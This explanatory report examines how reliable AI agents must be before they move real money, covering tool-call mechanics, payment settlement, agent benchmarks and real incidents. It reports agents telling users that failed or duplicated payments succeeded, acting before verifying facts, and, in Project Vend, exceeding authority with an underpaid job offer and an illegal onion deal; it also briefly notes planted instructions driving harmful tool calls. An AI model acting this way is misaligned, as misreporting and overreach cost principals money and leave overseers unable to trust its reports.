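# How reliable must AI agents be before they act on real money?

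## What happens when an AI agent acts on money?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps by calling software tools and reading what they return. Many of these tools only look things up, but others send payments, place trades, issue refunds or change account records, and a mistake with one of these can cost somebody money. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert's account of what brokerage firms told the US self-regulatory body FINRA, describes agents moving from discussion into early practical use. Firms are beginning to explore several types, including agents that analyse the market, generate a trading strategy and execute the transactions, with varying amounts of human oversight.

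A routine payment shows the mechanics better. Suppose a Dutch furniture maker owes EUR 12,480.00 to its timber supplier, Musterholz GmbH (both companies are invented). An employee in the furniture maker's accounts department tells the company's AI agent to pay the invoice.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces text. It has no login at the bank. Developers turn it into an agent by writing a program around it, and the two work together under a convention that Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, calls a contract. The developer specifies which operations are available and what form their inputs take, and the model determines when to request one. "The model never runs anything on its own," as the guide has it. For tools that the developer supplies, the loop goes like this:

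1. The program sends the model the user's instruction, along with a list of tools and the arguments each one takes.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that consists of a tool's name and its arguments.
3. The program reads the request and runs the operation.
4. The program sends the whole conversation back to the model, with the result added at the end.
5. The model replies with another tool call, which returns the loop to step 3, or with ordinary text, which usually means that it has finished.

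For the furniture maker the loop might turn four times. The model first requests the invoice and gets back its text, with the supplier's name, the amount, an account number and a due date. Next it requests the supplier's entry in the company's own records. It then requests a list of recent payments, in case somebody has already paid the bill. The fourth request is the payment itself, and it might look like this:

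| Field | Value | What the field does |
|---|---|---|
| tool | create_payment | Selects the operation |
| from_account | main operating account | Identifies the account to debit |
| payee_name | Musterholz GmbH | Gives the bank a name to compare with the account holder's |
| payee_iban | DE89 3704 0044 0532 0130 00 | Determines who receives the money |
| amount | 12480.00 | Sets the sum |
| currency | EUR | Sets the currency |
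| reference | INV-20871 | Lets both companies match the payment to the invoice |
| speed | instant | Chooses between an instant and an ordinary transfer |
| idempotency_key | inv-20871-payment | Lets the receiving system recognise a repeat of the request and refuse to pay twice |

At this stage the payment is still a few lines of text. The program could discard it, hold it for an hour or send it to an employee for review without any money moving. Any check on the agent's decision, human or automatic, has to happen between the request and its execution.

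Some errors are easy to catch automatically. Each tool has a schema, a formal description of the arguments it accepts, so the program can reject a call that has no amount or has a word where the number should be. The schema can't show whether EUR 12,480.00 is what the company owes. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, includes a simulated airline whose booking software also catches only some errors. The software returns an error if the agent enters a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile. It doesn't check the number of bags the passenger must pay for, which depends on membership status and cabin class, so the agent has to apply the airline's policy and enter the right number.

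The model sees very little of what happens after the request. Anthropic's guide notes that it receives the schema and the returned result, never the code in between. If the payment tool returns "accepted", the model has only that word, which may mean that the supplier has the money or just that the bank has queued the order.

### Read actions and write actions

The first three requests in the example are read actions, which fetch data without changing anything. The fourth is a write action, a tool call that changes something outside the model. Yao and colleagues divided the tools in their simulated shop this way, into seven write tools and eight others. Their scoring lets the agent look up any data, in any order, as long as it makes the correct changes to the database.

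That is a sensible way to think about money too, up to a point. A read action cannot pay the wrong company. But the account number in the fourth call came from the first or second call, and if the model picked up an old number there, the write action will send it to the bank.

The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, has four optional labels for tools. They indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive or only additive, whether a program can safely repeat a call with the same arguments, and whether the tool reaches outside entities. A program might skip the confirmation box for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one. Under the protocol, a program should assume that an unlabeled tool can make destructive changes, is unsafe to call again with the same arguments, and reaches outside entities, although programs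 vary in how strictly they do so.

These labels fit payments rather awkwardly. The developers give deleting files as an example of a destructive action, and they advise tool-makers to mark additive operations as non-destructive. A payment tool is arguably additive, since it creates a new record and deletes nothing, so a programmer who followed the advice literally could label a EUR 12,480.00 transfer as non-destructive. The labels are also only hints. A badly or dishonestly labelled tool will still run, and the developers tell anyone who needs a guarantee to enforce it by other means.

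### From payment order to settled payment

Once the program runs the call, the request becomes a payment order, an instruction to the bank to make a payment. From then on, the process is the same whether an agent or a clerk made the request.

**Authorisation** comes first, and the word has two easily confused senses. CPMI's *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, compiled by a committee of central banks, defines it as the approval or consent given for a transaction. *How do card payments work?*, from New Zealand's central bank (RBNZ), uses it for the step in which the payer's bank checks that funds are available. The furniture maker's order must be authorised in both senses. Checking for funds is arithmetic. For consent, the bank relies on the credentials that come with the order, which belong to the company. The bank therefore treats the company as having consented,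 whether or not any employee looked at the table above.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) has required euro-area banks since October 2025 to offer a check on the payee just before the payer authorises a payment. The payer's bank compares the name in the order with the name on the account and warns the payer if they differ. This matters because the account number alone determines where the money goes. A bank that sends EUR 12,480.00 to the account in the order has executed the order correctly, even if the name is wrong. The payer can ignore the warning. If an agent is making the payment, the warning would presumably arrive as another line of text in a tool result, and the model would decide whether to heed it. Businesses that submit many payment orders as a package may opt out of the check, and accounts departments often pay their suppliers this way.

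In **clearing**, the banks exchange and match payment information before any money changes hands. They may also net the payments against each other, so that only the difference has to move. In older retail systems, banks submitted payments in batches at set times of day. Instant systems process each payment separately, around the clock.

**Settlement** discharges the obligation by moving the money from the furniture maker's account to the supplier's. If the two companies use different banks, the banks must also settle with each other, which they do through the central banks' own systems, according to *How do payments work?* from DNB, the Dutch central bank. For an instant transfer in euro, the supplier's bank must make the money available within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order. If no confirmation arrives by then, the payer's bank must immediately restore the payer's account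 to its earlier state. The industry's own rulebook allows only nine seconds, at any hour of any day, according to the European Payments Council's *SEPA Instant Credit Transfer*. The scheme no longer has a maximum amount, though individual banks may set one. Without such a limit, a misplaced decimal point that turned the invoice into EUR 1,248,000.00 would lead to a payment that settled just as fast, provided the account held enough.

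**Finality** is the point after which the sender of a payment or trade can no longer revoke it. It comes before what the CPMI glossary calls final settlement, the irrevocable and unconditional transfer of the asset, which happens at a legally defined moment. Under EU law, for example, a customer generally cannot withdraw a payment order once the bank has received it, even though the money has not yet moved. This mattered less with older batch systems, because a clerk who noticed a mistake could phone the bank and might persuade it to pull the order before the next batch went out. An instant transfer leaves no time for that, so the furniture maker can in effect change its mind only until the program runs its agent's tool call.

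Securities trades commonly settle some days after the parties agree to them. In the glossary's example, "T+2" means two days after the trade date. The delay doesn't give the buyer a right to cancel, so an agent that has bought the wrong shares generally has to sell them at whatever price the market then offers.

The last step is **reconciliation**, which compares two independent records of the same transactions to find differences. The furniture maker compares its own ledger, where the agent has marked invoice INV-20871 as paid, with the bank's statement, which shows EUR 12,480.00 going out. This should reveal a missing or duplicate payment, but it may well miss a payment to the wrong account, because the amount and reference still match. The company might learn of that error only when Musterholz sends a reminder. Either way, the company discovers the error after the payment is final.

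### Whose agent it is

The furniture maker's agent works inside the company whose money it spends. Other agents handle money from inside a bank, or from outside it on behalf of a private customer. These arrangements differ in who can stop a bad decision.

A bank's or broker's own agent has the most direct access to money. The same firm runs the agent, the tools and the accounts, so it can see every step and place checks anywhere between the model's request and the ledger. The agent also acts on other people's money. According to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), British banks were ahead of their European rivals in trials of agents for customer-facing tasks. Ruppert's list of risks includes agents that act without human validation and approval, and agents that exceed the user's actual or intended authority. Brokers have long supervised employees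 for both problems, but he points out that agents lack employees' tacit knowledge and may be less predictable than ordinary supervision assumes.

In a business's accounts department, the company controls the agent and the payment tool, and the bank controls everything after the payment order arrives. The bank knows its customer's credentials and perhaps its habits, but it has not seen the invoice. Only the company's own records can show whether EUR 12,480.00 is the right amount, so the company has to check the substance of the payment.

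A customer's personal agent acts from outside the bank. EU law already provides for something similar. According to DNB, the current payment services directive requires banks to give other firms, including those that make payments on a customer's behalf, access to the customer's account if the customer has given permission. When such a firm initiates a payment, the payment becomes final even sooner. In an answer to a question about the directive, the EBA, the EU's banking regulator, quotes the rule that the payer may not revoke the order after giving the outside firm consent to initiate it. The moment of consent is clear enough when someone taps "pay" once in an app, but it is harder to identify when a customer tells an agent in March to keep the household bills paid and the agent sends a transfer in June. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted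 its position on the directive's planned successors on 29 October 2026.

There appears to be some demand for personal agents. Retail Banker International reports research for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in which a fifth of people, equivalent to 11 million adults, said they were likely to use AI that acts autonomously within preset goals. They were only stating an intention, and they also had worries about trust and control. Still, the regulator takes the trend seriously. *The Mills Review*, which the FCA published in July 2026, describes AI as moving "from recommending to acting" while firms and consumers both delegate more.

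### A score and a payment

People who want to know whether an agent is good enough for this work will probably see a benchmark score first. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models or agents. The result is usually a single percentage, and τ-bench shows why. Conversations with an agent can reach the same outcome by many routes, and human judges are slow and disagree with one another. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote 165 tasks for their shop and airline, each with only one correct final state of the database. A program compares the database after the conversation with the correct version, checks that the agent gave the customer any required information, and scores the task one or zero. The researchers mainly compared agents by their average score over all tasks, called the success rate, though they also proposed pass^k, which measures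 whether an agent succeeds every time it repeats a task. The average is easy to compute, leaves little room for dispute and ranks any two agents.

The furniture maker, by contrast, already has an agent and needs to know whether it may send this kind of payment while nobody is watching. Regulators and legislators are working on related problems. PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the FCA plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026) reports that members of the US House pressed witnesses on 2 December 2026 about who should pay when an agent exceeds its authority. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, quotes the Mills Review's finding that "capable models still require controls for reliability, consistency, explainability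 and accountability". What must a company or a bank show about an agent, and about the controls around it, before a call like create_payment may run without a person checking it?

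## How do tool calls go wrong when the tool moves money?

To decide what evidence to ask for, the furniture maker needs to know which errors its agent could make. The payment to Musterholz could go wrong in at least eight ways.

| Kind of error | How it could happen with invoice INV-20871 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent sets up a monthly standing order instead of a single payment | Musterholz receives EUR 12,480.00 every month |
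| Wrong argument | The agent misplaces the decimal point, enters USD for EUR, copies an old account number or misreads the due date | The wrong sum goes out, or it goes to the wrong account or on the wrong day |
| Duplicate payment | The bank's reply gets lost and the agent sends the request again | Musterholz receives EUR 24,960.00 |
| Wrong order | The agent pays first and looks at the list of recent payments afterwards | A colleague's earlier payment comes to light too late |
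| Action beyond authority | The agent also pays two other overdue invoices that nobody mentioned | Money leaves the account without the company's consent |
| Omitted action | The agent pays but doesn't mark the invoice as paid | Somebody may pay it again next week |
| Result ignored or invented | The agent looks up the new account number and uses the old one, or makes one up | The money goes to the wrong account, or the payment fails |
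| False report | The payment fails and the agent tells the employee that it went through | Musterholz goes unpaid and nobody follows it up |

These categories overlap, since an omitted ledger entry can easily lead to a duplicate payment. Some errors are also easier to spot than others. Someone who sees only the create_payment call has a fair chance of noticing a wrong tool or an absurd amount. They would need the rest of the conversation and the company's records to notice that the agent skipped a check or had paid the same bill an hour earlier.

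Instructions planted in a document or web page can also cause harmful calls. In *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, planted instructions accounted for 25.4% of harmful runs, but misunderstood tasks accounted for 47.7%.

### Valid in form, wrong in substance

The tool's schema checks only the form of each argument, so it would accept a wrong amount, such as 1248000.00, or a wrong currency, such as USD. The account number gets a slightly better check because its check digits, the 89 in DE89, catch most typing mistakes. But if the agent copies Musterholz's old account number from last year's invoice, or another supplier's number from the next line of a list, the check digits will still be correct. A tool that schedules payments also needs a date, and a due date of 04/05/2027 could mean April 5 or May 4.

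To catch these errors, the program would need information on how much the furniture maker owes, to whom and by when, which is what the company asked the agent to find out.

Sometimes the instruction leaves the right value open. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025; unrelated to the coding test of the same name) reports that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions in τ-bench lacked necessary detail. In one example, the customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the benchmark accepts only one of them. This is unfair as a test question, but it would be normal for an employee to write such an instruction. The paper also describes calls that are valid in syntax but break the airline's or shop's rules, and attributes them to the model losing track of much earlier instructions in long conversations.

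### Errors in write actions

Cuadron and colleagues mainly asked whether all of an agent's steps matter equally. They took 297 to 690 runs for each combination of model (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Thinking) and domain (airline and shop), and sorted the steps into read and write actions. For each run, they counted how far the number of actions of each kind differed from the number in a successful reference run. They used a logistic regression to estimate how much each additional mismatch lowered the odds of success.

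| Mismatch with the reference run | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| One write action too many or too few | 87–96% lower odds | 55–92% lower odds |
| One read action too many or too few | 4–19% lower odds | 1–9% lower odds |

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of success of 4 to 1. Cutting those odds by 96% leaves 0.16 to 1, or about a 14% chance of success. Write actions made up only 14–18% of all steps, so most of the risk came from a small part of each conversation.

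Part of this result follows from τ-bench's scoring, which ignores extra read actions as long as the final database is correct. The regression also uses only the number of actions, not their contents, so an agent that sends the one required payment to the wrong account shows no mismatch. The figures are a good reason to concentrate on write actions, but they don't show how often agents get the amount or the payee wrong.

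### Paying before checking

An agent can make the right payment without first establishing that it is right. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who wants a refund for a duplicate charge. The agent might refund the correct charge in the correct amount but never check that it was a duplicate. A benchmark that scores only the final state of the database would give the agent full marks.

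Lin and colleagues' own benchmark, SafeActBench, also checks how the agent reached its result. It has 656 cases, 144 of which concern legal and financial operations. Each case has a hidden list of facts that the agent must establish before it acts, and a program checks the record of tool calls against the list. The facts must concern the right item, so an agent that reads an amount of $49.99 from one charge hasn't established the amount of another, even if the two match. Lin and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each with two different programs running the loop.

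In cases that called for a single action, agents acted before they had the required evidence in 37–67% of the runs in which they acted. When they gathered the evidence first, they acted correctly in 93–100% of runs for nine of the ten combinations of model and program. The agents seem able to recognize a justified action. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's own program, judged 97.7% of cases correctly when it only had to say whether a proposed action should go ahead. But it succeeded in 60.3% of the single-action cases when it had to investigate and act by itself.

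Many of the premature actions may have been correct, so the 37–67% is not a rate of wrong payments. Similarly, an agent that never checks the list of recent payments will usually be right, because most invoices haven't been paid already, but it will pay a bill twice if a colleague has already paid it by hand. A company that judged the agent by its results might therefore see months of correct payments before it learned that the agent had been skipping the check.

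Lin and colleagues then made one decisive record unavailable in 43 of the cases and ran three of the cheaper models on them. The agents acted less often but still went ahead in about half of the runs. Oddly, they became more cautious when the person making the request said the missing record had already been checked and was fine. One model went ahead in only six of the 43 cases, down from 23.

Agents also left out actions in longer jobs. In tasks where each action depended on the one before, 12–33% of runs ended with only some of the actions carried out. For the furniture maker, this might mean that a payment is made but not recorded in the ledger.

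### Skipping a lookup or ignoring its result

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) distinguishes agents that never look up a figure they need from agents that look it up and then report something else. These failures look the same in a final score. The benchmark has 1,000 short tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns an invented value that differs from what the model would probably remember, such as an unexpected share price. If the remembered value appears in the answer, the model has ignored the tool. The other 250 tasks need no tool and test whether the model calls one anyway. A rule-based program and two language models labelled each answer by majority vote.

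The best of the 19 models, Grok-4.3, used its tools properly in 86.33% of the tasks that needed one. Most of its failures were skipped lookups (11.80% of tasks), but it also ignored the result in 1.74% and added invented details in 0.13%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 skipped the lookup in 15.64% and ignored the result in 4.41%. A much smaller model, which Soni left out of the ranking, made no proper tool calls, but its answers sometimes named the tool and gave a plausible figure as if it had used it.

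Models ignored tool results most often in finance, where the median rate was 12.24%, against 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that models may use share prices and company valuations they remember instead of the figures the tool returns. The finance rate is probably too high because it comes from the rule-based program alone, which can mark a correct answer as wrong if it is worded differently from the expected answer. The three labellers also agreed with one another least in finance.

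The benchmark also has no write actions, and each task takes a single exchange. Stronger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have since appeared. Still, the same mistakes would matter in accounts work. An agent that has seen Musterholz's old account number many times might well use it even after looking up the new one.

### How a supplier gets paid twice

An agent can make a duplicate payment even when it behaves sensibly. This can happen if the furniture maker's payment tool has no idempotency key, or if the agent makes up a new key for its second attempt.

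1. The agent requests a payment of EUR 12,480.00 to Musterholz, and the program sends the order to the bank.
2. The bank carries out the order, and Musterholz has the money within seconds.
3. The bank sends a confirmation, but the connection fails and the confirmation never arrives.
4. The program gives up waiting and returns the word "timeout" to the model.
5. The model requests the payment again. The bank receives what looks like a new and valid order, and carries it out.
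6. This time the confirmation arrives. The agent marks the invoice as paid, and Musterholz has EUR 24,960.00.

At step 4, the model would have received the same word if the bank had never got the order, and then sending it again would have been correct. Better reasoning about the invoice doesn't help, because the reasoning was fine. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses a lost payment confirmation to make this point about techniques that let agents reflect and try again. These techniques work when the first attempt was a mistake, but here it succeeded, so trying again would pay the invoice twice.

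The obvious precaution is to check the list of recent payments before retrying. If the first payment appears, the agent can stop, but if it doesn't, the agent still can't be sure that the payment failed. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a test built around software tasks, distinguishes three situations in which a search can fail, and these apply easily to payments.

| What happened to the first order | What the list shows | Effect of paying again |
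|---|---|---|
| It failed before the bank carried it out | No payment | Musterholz gets paid once |
| The bank is still processing it | No payment yet | Musterholz gets paid twice |
| The bank has paid, but the list is out of date | No payment yet | Musterholz gets paid twice |

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often this happens with recent models. Li built a simulation of six online services, including one for billing, and introduced faults into the agents' requests. Nine models worked through tasks such as charging several customers for an invoice and then notifying the finance department. A program compared each of the 25,930 runs with a complete record of what the services had done.

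When only the reply had gone missing, the six strongest models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. They nearly always checked first and found that the action had already happened. Two weaker models repeated it in 18% of runs. But when the first request was still under way, the same six models produced duplicates in 56% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did best, at 25%. In all 123 runs where the agent waited at least a minute before sending the request again, the action still happened twice. When the network delivered a request twice, the duplicate rate was 74%, and the agent saw no error that might have prompted a check.

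Li also proved that checking alone can't solve the problem. Suppose an agent will eventually resend a payment if the first order failed. If the first order is instead delayed for longer than the agent is willing to wait, the agent sees exactly the same things until then, so it resends the payment and the supplier gets paid twice. The agent can avoid this only if it knows the longest possible delay, or if the bank accepts idempotency keys and both requests carry the same one.

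These percentages cover only runs in which Li had caused a fault, so they are far higher than the share of all payments that an agent would duplicate. Most of the simulated services handled things like emails and support tickets. The billing service accepted idempotency keys, and across all actions that accepted them, the strongest models produced duplicates in only 1.5% of runs with a fault. The 56% figure matters mainly to companies whose payment tools lack such keys.

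Each of Li's tasks ended with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six of the models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on the faults that a check could have resolved. The employee at the furniture maker probably wouldn't include such a sentence, because people don't usually tell a colleague to pay a bill exactly once.

A retry can also come from the program instead of the model, since many programs automatically resend requests that time out. When Li added this feature, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the program repeated the request before any error reached the model.

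In 90% of the runs with a duplicate in Li's main experiment, the agent reported that it had completed the task, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. An employee who reads that invoice INV-20871 has been paid has no reason to suspect that it was paid twice. An agent can also report success after a tool call has failed. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) test only what the agent tells the user, using 100 tasks in which the tool has already failed. In some versions of the tasks, the user puts pressure on the agent, which is realistic because people waiting for a payment to go through rarely want to hear that it might not have.

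### Cases with real money

Most public reports of agents losing money in ordinary use come from experiments run by people who had reason to write about them. Banks and accounting departments have less reason to publish their mistakes, so these reports can't show how common such losses are.

Project Vend is the best-documented case. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, it took payments through Venmo but for a time told customers to pay into an account it had invented. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without finding out what they cost, and the shop's value fell most sharply when it bought a lot of them to sell at a loss. Customers talked it into giving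 discounts and free goods, including a tungsten cube.

Anthropic doesn't say how much money, if any, customers sent to the invented account. It blames the losses partly on missing tools, such as software for keeping track of customers, and partly on the model's training as a helpful assistant, which made the model too willing to agree to requests. Anthropic makes the model, but its report is detailed and unflattering.

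In a second phase, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, could see what it had paid for each item, and had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) shows that weeks with a loss largely disappeared, but the agent still went beyond its authority. After a report of shoplifting, it offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It was also ready to agree to a fixed price for 400 pounds of onions, a $260 deal that would have broken a 1958 US law against trading onion futures. A second agent meant to supervise the first did not object to the deal, which fell through only because an employee pointed out the law. Anthropic had given the agent no access to a payment interface, so that a person had to approve each purchase.

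The Wall Street Journal then ran the shop in its own newsroom and stopped after three weeks, according to Futurism's *King Claudius*. The trial gives some outside confirmation that the agent could lose money, but it is weaker evidence of ordinary errors because the reporters were trying to trick the agent.

Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses, including a café in Stockholm. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's description of the first week's orders, in which the agent bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Any ordering system would have accepted both orders. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the mistakes showed up in the café's figures. The sums were presumably modest, and the details again come from the company running the experiment.

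The **Lobstar Wilde** case involved far more money. In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave this agent a cryptocurrency wallet with $50,000 in it, a social media account and permission to trade. Strangers created a token in the agent's name and gave it 5% of the supply. The agent began buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token at a time and sending it to people who asked for money online. Then one person asked for about $320 for an uncle's medical treatment, and the agent sent all of its roughly 52 million tokens.

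Pash, writing as pashpashpash, explained the cause in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent's previous session had crashed because the name in a tool call was longer than 200 characters. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. It picked up its habit of giving money away from them, but did not learn that it already owned 52 million tokens, a fact it had never saved to a file. It bought about $300 worth of tokens, checked its balance, and mistook the whole balance for the purchase. The wallet had returned the correct balance, and the transfer was correctly formatted. Checking the balance before the purchase would have revealed the error.

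The transfer is well confirmed because it appears on the public blockchain. Whale Alert puts it at about 52.4 million tokens, worth some $442,000. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives a value of $441,000, while Sikder's *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (2026) reports roughly $250,000 at the time.

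The explanation for the transfer comes mainly from Pash. According to Whale Alert, other observers suspected a misplaced decimal point. Pash's version seems more likely, since a decimal error would have matched the agent's entire holding only by coincidence. But he was hardly a neutral witness, because the publicity set off heavy trading that paid fees into the agent's wallet. By his account, the wallet ended the day with more than $300,000. Nobody could reverse the transfer, and the recipient sold part of the tokens for about $40,000.

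## What does a wrong payment or trade cost, and who bears the loss?

The Lobstar Wilde agent mistook its whole balance for a $300 purchase. If it had reported this to Pash instead of acting on it, he could have checked the wallet and corrected the mistake at no cost. But it sent the tokens, and nobody could get them back.

### Wrong answers and wrong actions

A wrong answer does harm only if somebody relies on it. If an employee asks the furniture maker's agent how much the company owes Musterholz and it answers "EUR 1,248,000.00", the employee will probably check the invoice. But if the agent pays that sum by instant transfer, the employee learns of the mistake after the money has gone.

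An agent can also repeat a mistake quickly. A clerk who misreads the date 04/05/2027 on one invoice may suspect a mistake by the third, but a model with the same instructions will tend to misread every invoice with that layout, and it may process hundreds in an hour. An error rate of 0.5% could therefore mean 50 unrelated errors among 10,000 payments, or one misunderstanding that caused 50 wrong payments in an afternoon. Errors spread over a month give the company more time to step in.

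A wrong payment can also harm other people. If the agent pays the wrong account, the furniture maker still owes Musterholz EUR 12,480.00, and EU law on late payment lets Musterholz add interest and at least EUR 40 in compensation. Musterholz may need the money to pay wages. When a bank's own agent debits the wrong customer, that customer's rent payment may bounce.

A business usually makes many small payments and a few very large ones. An error in one of the large payments can cost more than all the year's other errors combined.

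### Which payments can the sender take back?

The same mistake costs more or less depending on how the money moved.

| Type of payment | Can the sender cancel it? | How the money might come back |
|---|---|---|
| Instant bank transfer | Generally not, once the bank has the order | The sender's bank asks for it, and the recipient usually has to agree |
| Card payment | Not alone, but the merchant can refund it | The cardholder disputes the charge through the bank that issued the card |
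| Securities trade | No, once the trade has taken place | The other party agrees to cancel, or the exchange cancels a trade at an absurd price; otherwise the buyer resells |
| Crypto transfer | No, once the network has confirmed it | The recipient sends it back |

Paying a regular supplier EUR 12,480.00 twice is a fairly cheap error, even by instant transfer, because an honest supplier will normally return the extra payment or deduct it from the next invoice. If the money goes to a stranger's account, the furniture maker may never recover it and might have to sue somebody whose name it doesn't know.

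Card payments are the easiest to contest because the card networks run a procedure for it. The cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card, which can claim the money back from the merchant's bank through a chargeback. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade body for US retail banks, notes that the networks voluntarily protect cardholders beyond what federal law requires and cover the expense with fees on merchants. The association expects that some agents may choose newer, cheaper payment systems, such as those built on stablecoins (crypto tokens that track the value of a currency), which may not offer the same protection. An agent told to keep fees low could give up its user's right to a chargeback to save a few cents, and the user might never find out.

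A mistaken securities trade usually loses only a fraction of the sum involved. An agent that buys EUR 100,000 of the wrong shares can sell them again. If the price falls by 1% before it does, the mistake costs EUR 1,000 plus fees. A transfer of EUR 100,000 to the wrong account puts the full amount at risk.

### Two agents with the same error rate

The average loss per payment depends on three numbers:

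expected loss = p × L × (1 − r)

Here p is the probability of an error, L is the average amount misdirected per error, and r is the share of that amount the company recovers.

Suppose two agents each make 10,000 payments a month and get 0.5% of them wrong, which is 50 payments. Agent A credits refunds to customers' shop accounts. Its average error is EUR 40, and the shop can recover 90% of the money, so an error costs EUR 4 on average. Agent B pays suppliers by instant transfer. Of its 50 errors, 49 cost EUR 4 each, but one sends EUR 250,000 to someone who keeps it.

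| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Monthly loss from small errors | 50 × EUR 4 = EUR 200 | 49 × EUR 4 = EUR 196 |
| Monthly loss from large errors | None | 1 × EUR 250,000 |
| Expected loss per month | EUR 200 | EUR 250,196 |
| Expected loss per payment | EUR 0.02 | EUR 25.02 |

Agent B loses about 1,250 times as much money a month as Agent A. If its developers cut the number of errors of both sizes by 99%, its error rate would fall to 0.005%, far below Agent A's, but it would still lose about EUR 2,500 a month, compared with Agent A's EUR 200. To match Agent A's losses, it could make only one error in about 250,000 payments. A company that chose between them by error rate could therefore easily pick the one that loses more money.

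The expected loss also doesn't show how much losses can vary from month to month. If the large errors in the original example occur at random, about 37% of months will pass without one, and in those months Agent B's losses will look like Agent A's. In the other months, Agent B will lose EUR 250,000 or more. A big bank can absorb that loss, but a furniture maker with EUR 200,000 in its account may go out of business, even if the agent had saved it money on average until then.

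The example also ignores staff time. If each correction takes 20 minutes, 50 corrections take about 17 hours, which would cost the shop more than the EUR 200 it loses in refunds. Small errors therefore cost more than the table shows, though not by nearly enough to close the gap.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Conventional software has already caused losses like Agent B's. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the incident in its October 2013 order against the firm.

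Knight's routing program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg once a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, so when the market opened, the same signal started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

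The eighth server then kept sending orders to buy and sell shares for customers whose orders were already complete, because the part of Knight's system that had recorded this didn't pass the information to the router. This is much the same fault as a duplicate payment after a lost confirmation, but it happened about 1,500 times a second. From 212 customer orders, the router produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own. It lost about 7% of those two positions combined.

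Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and Power Peg started on those too.

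Knight could undo very little of this. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%. Investors trading the affected shares got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. Knight needed a $400 million rescue within days, merged with a competitor the next year and paid a $12 million penalty to the SEC.

### Citigroup and Revlon's lenders

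In the Citigroup case, people made a mistake with a single payment. Citigroup's main bank, Citibank, administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. According to court records, Citibank meant to pass on about $7.8 million of interest to the lenders on 11 August 2020. Instead it sent them nearly $900 million, most of it the bank's own money, repaying a loan that wasn't due until 2023.

The bank's software could make this interest payment only if staff entered it as a repayment of the whole loan and redirected the principal to an internal account. Redirecting the principal required filling in three fields, but staff filled in only one. Three people handled the payment, under a stricter form of the dual approval that many banks use, and all three thought one field was enough. The software showed a warning that money would leave the bank, but it gave no amount, and some money was supposed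 to leave. An AI payment agent could easily make the same mistake, because every value entered was valid and the error was in misunderstanding what the fields meant.

Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million. Under New York law, a creditor who receives a mistaken payment can sometimes keep it if the payment settles a real debt and the creditor didn't know about the mistake. In February 2021 a federal judge ruled for the lenders, who argued that they had received exactly what Revlon owed them. Citibank didn't recover the rest until an appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022. The appeals court held that the New York rule didn't cover a debt that wasn't yet due, and that the size and timing of the payment should have made the lenders ask questions.

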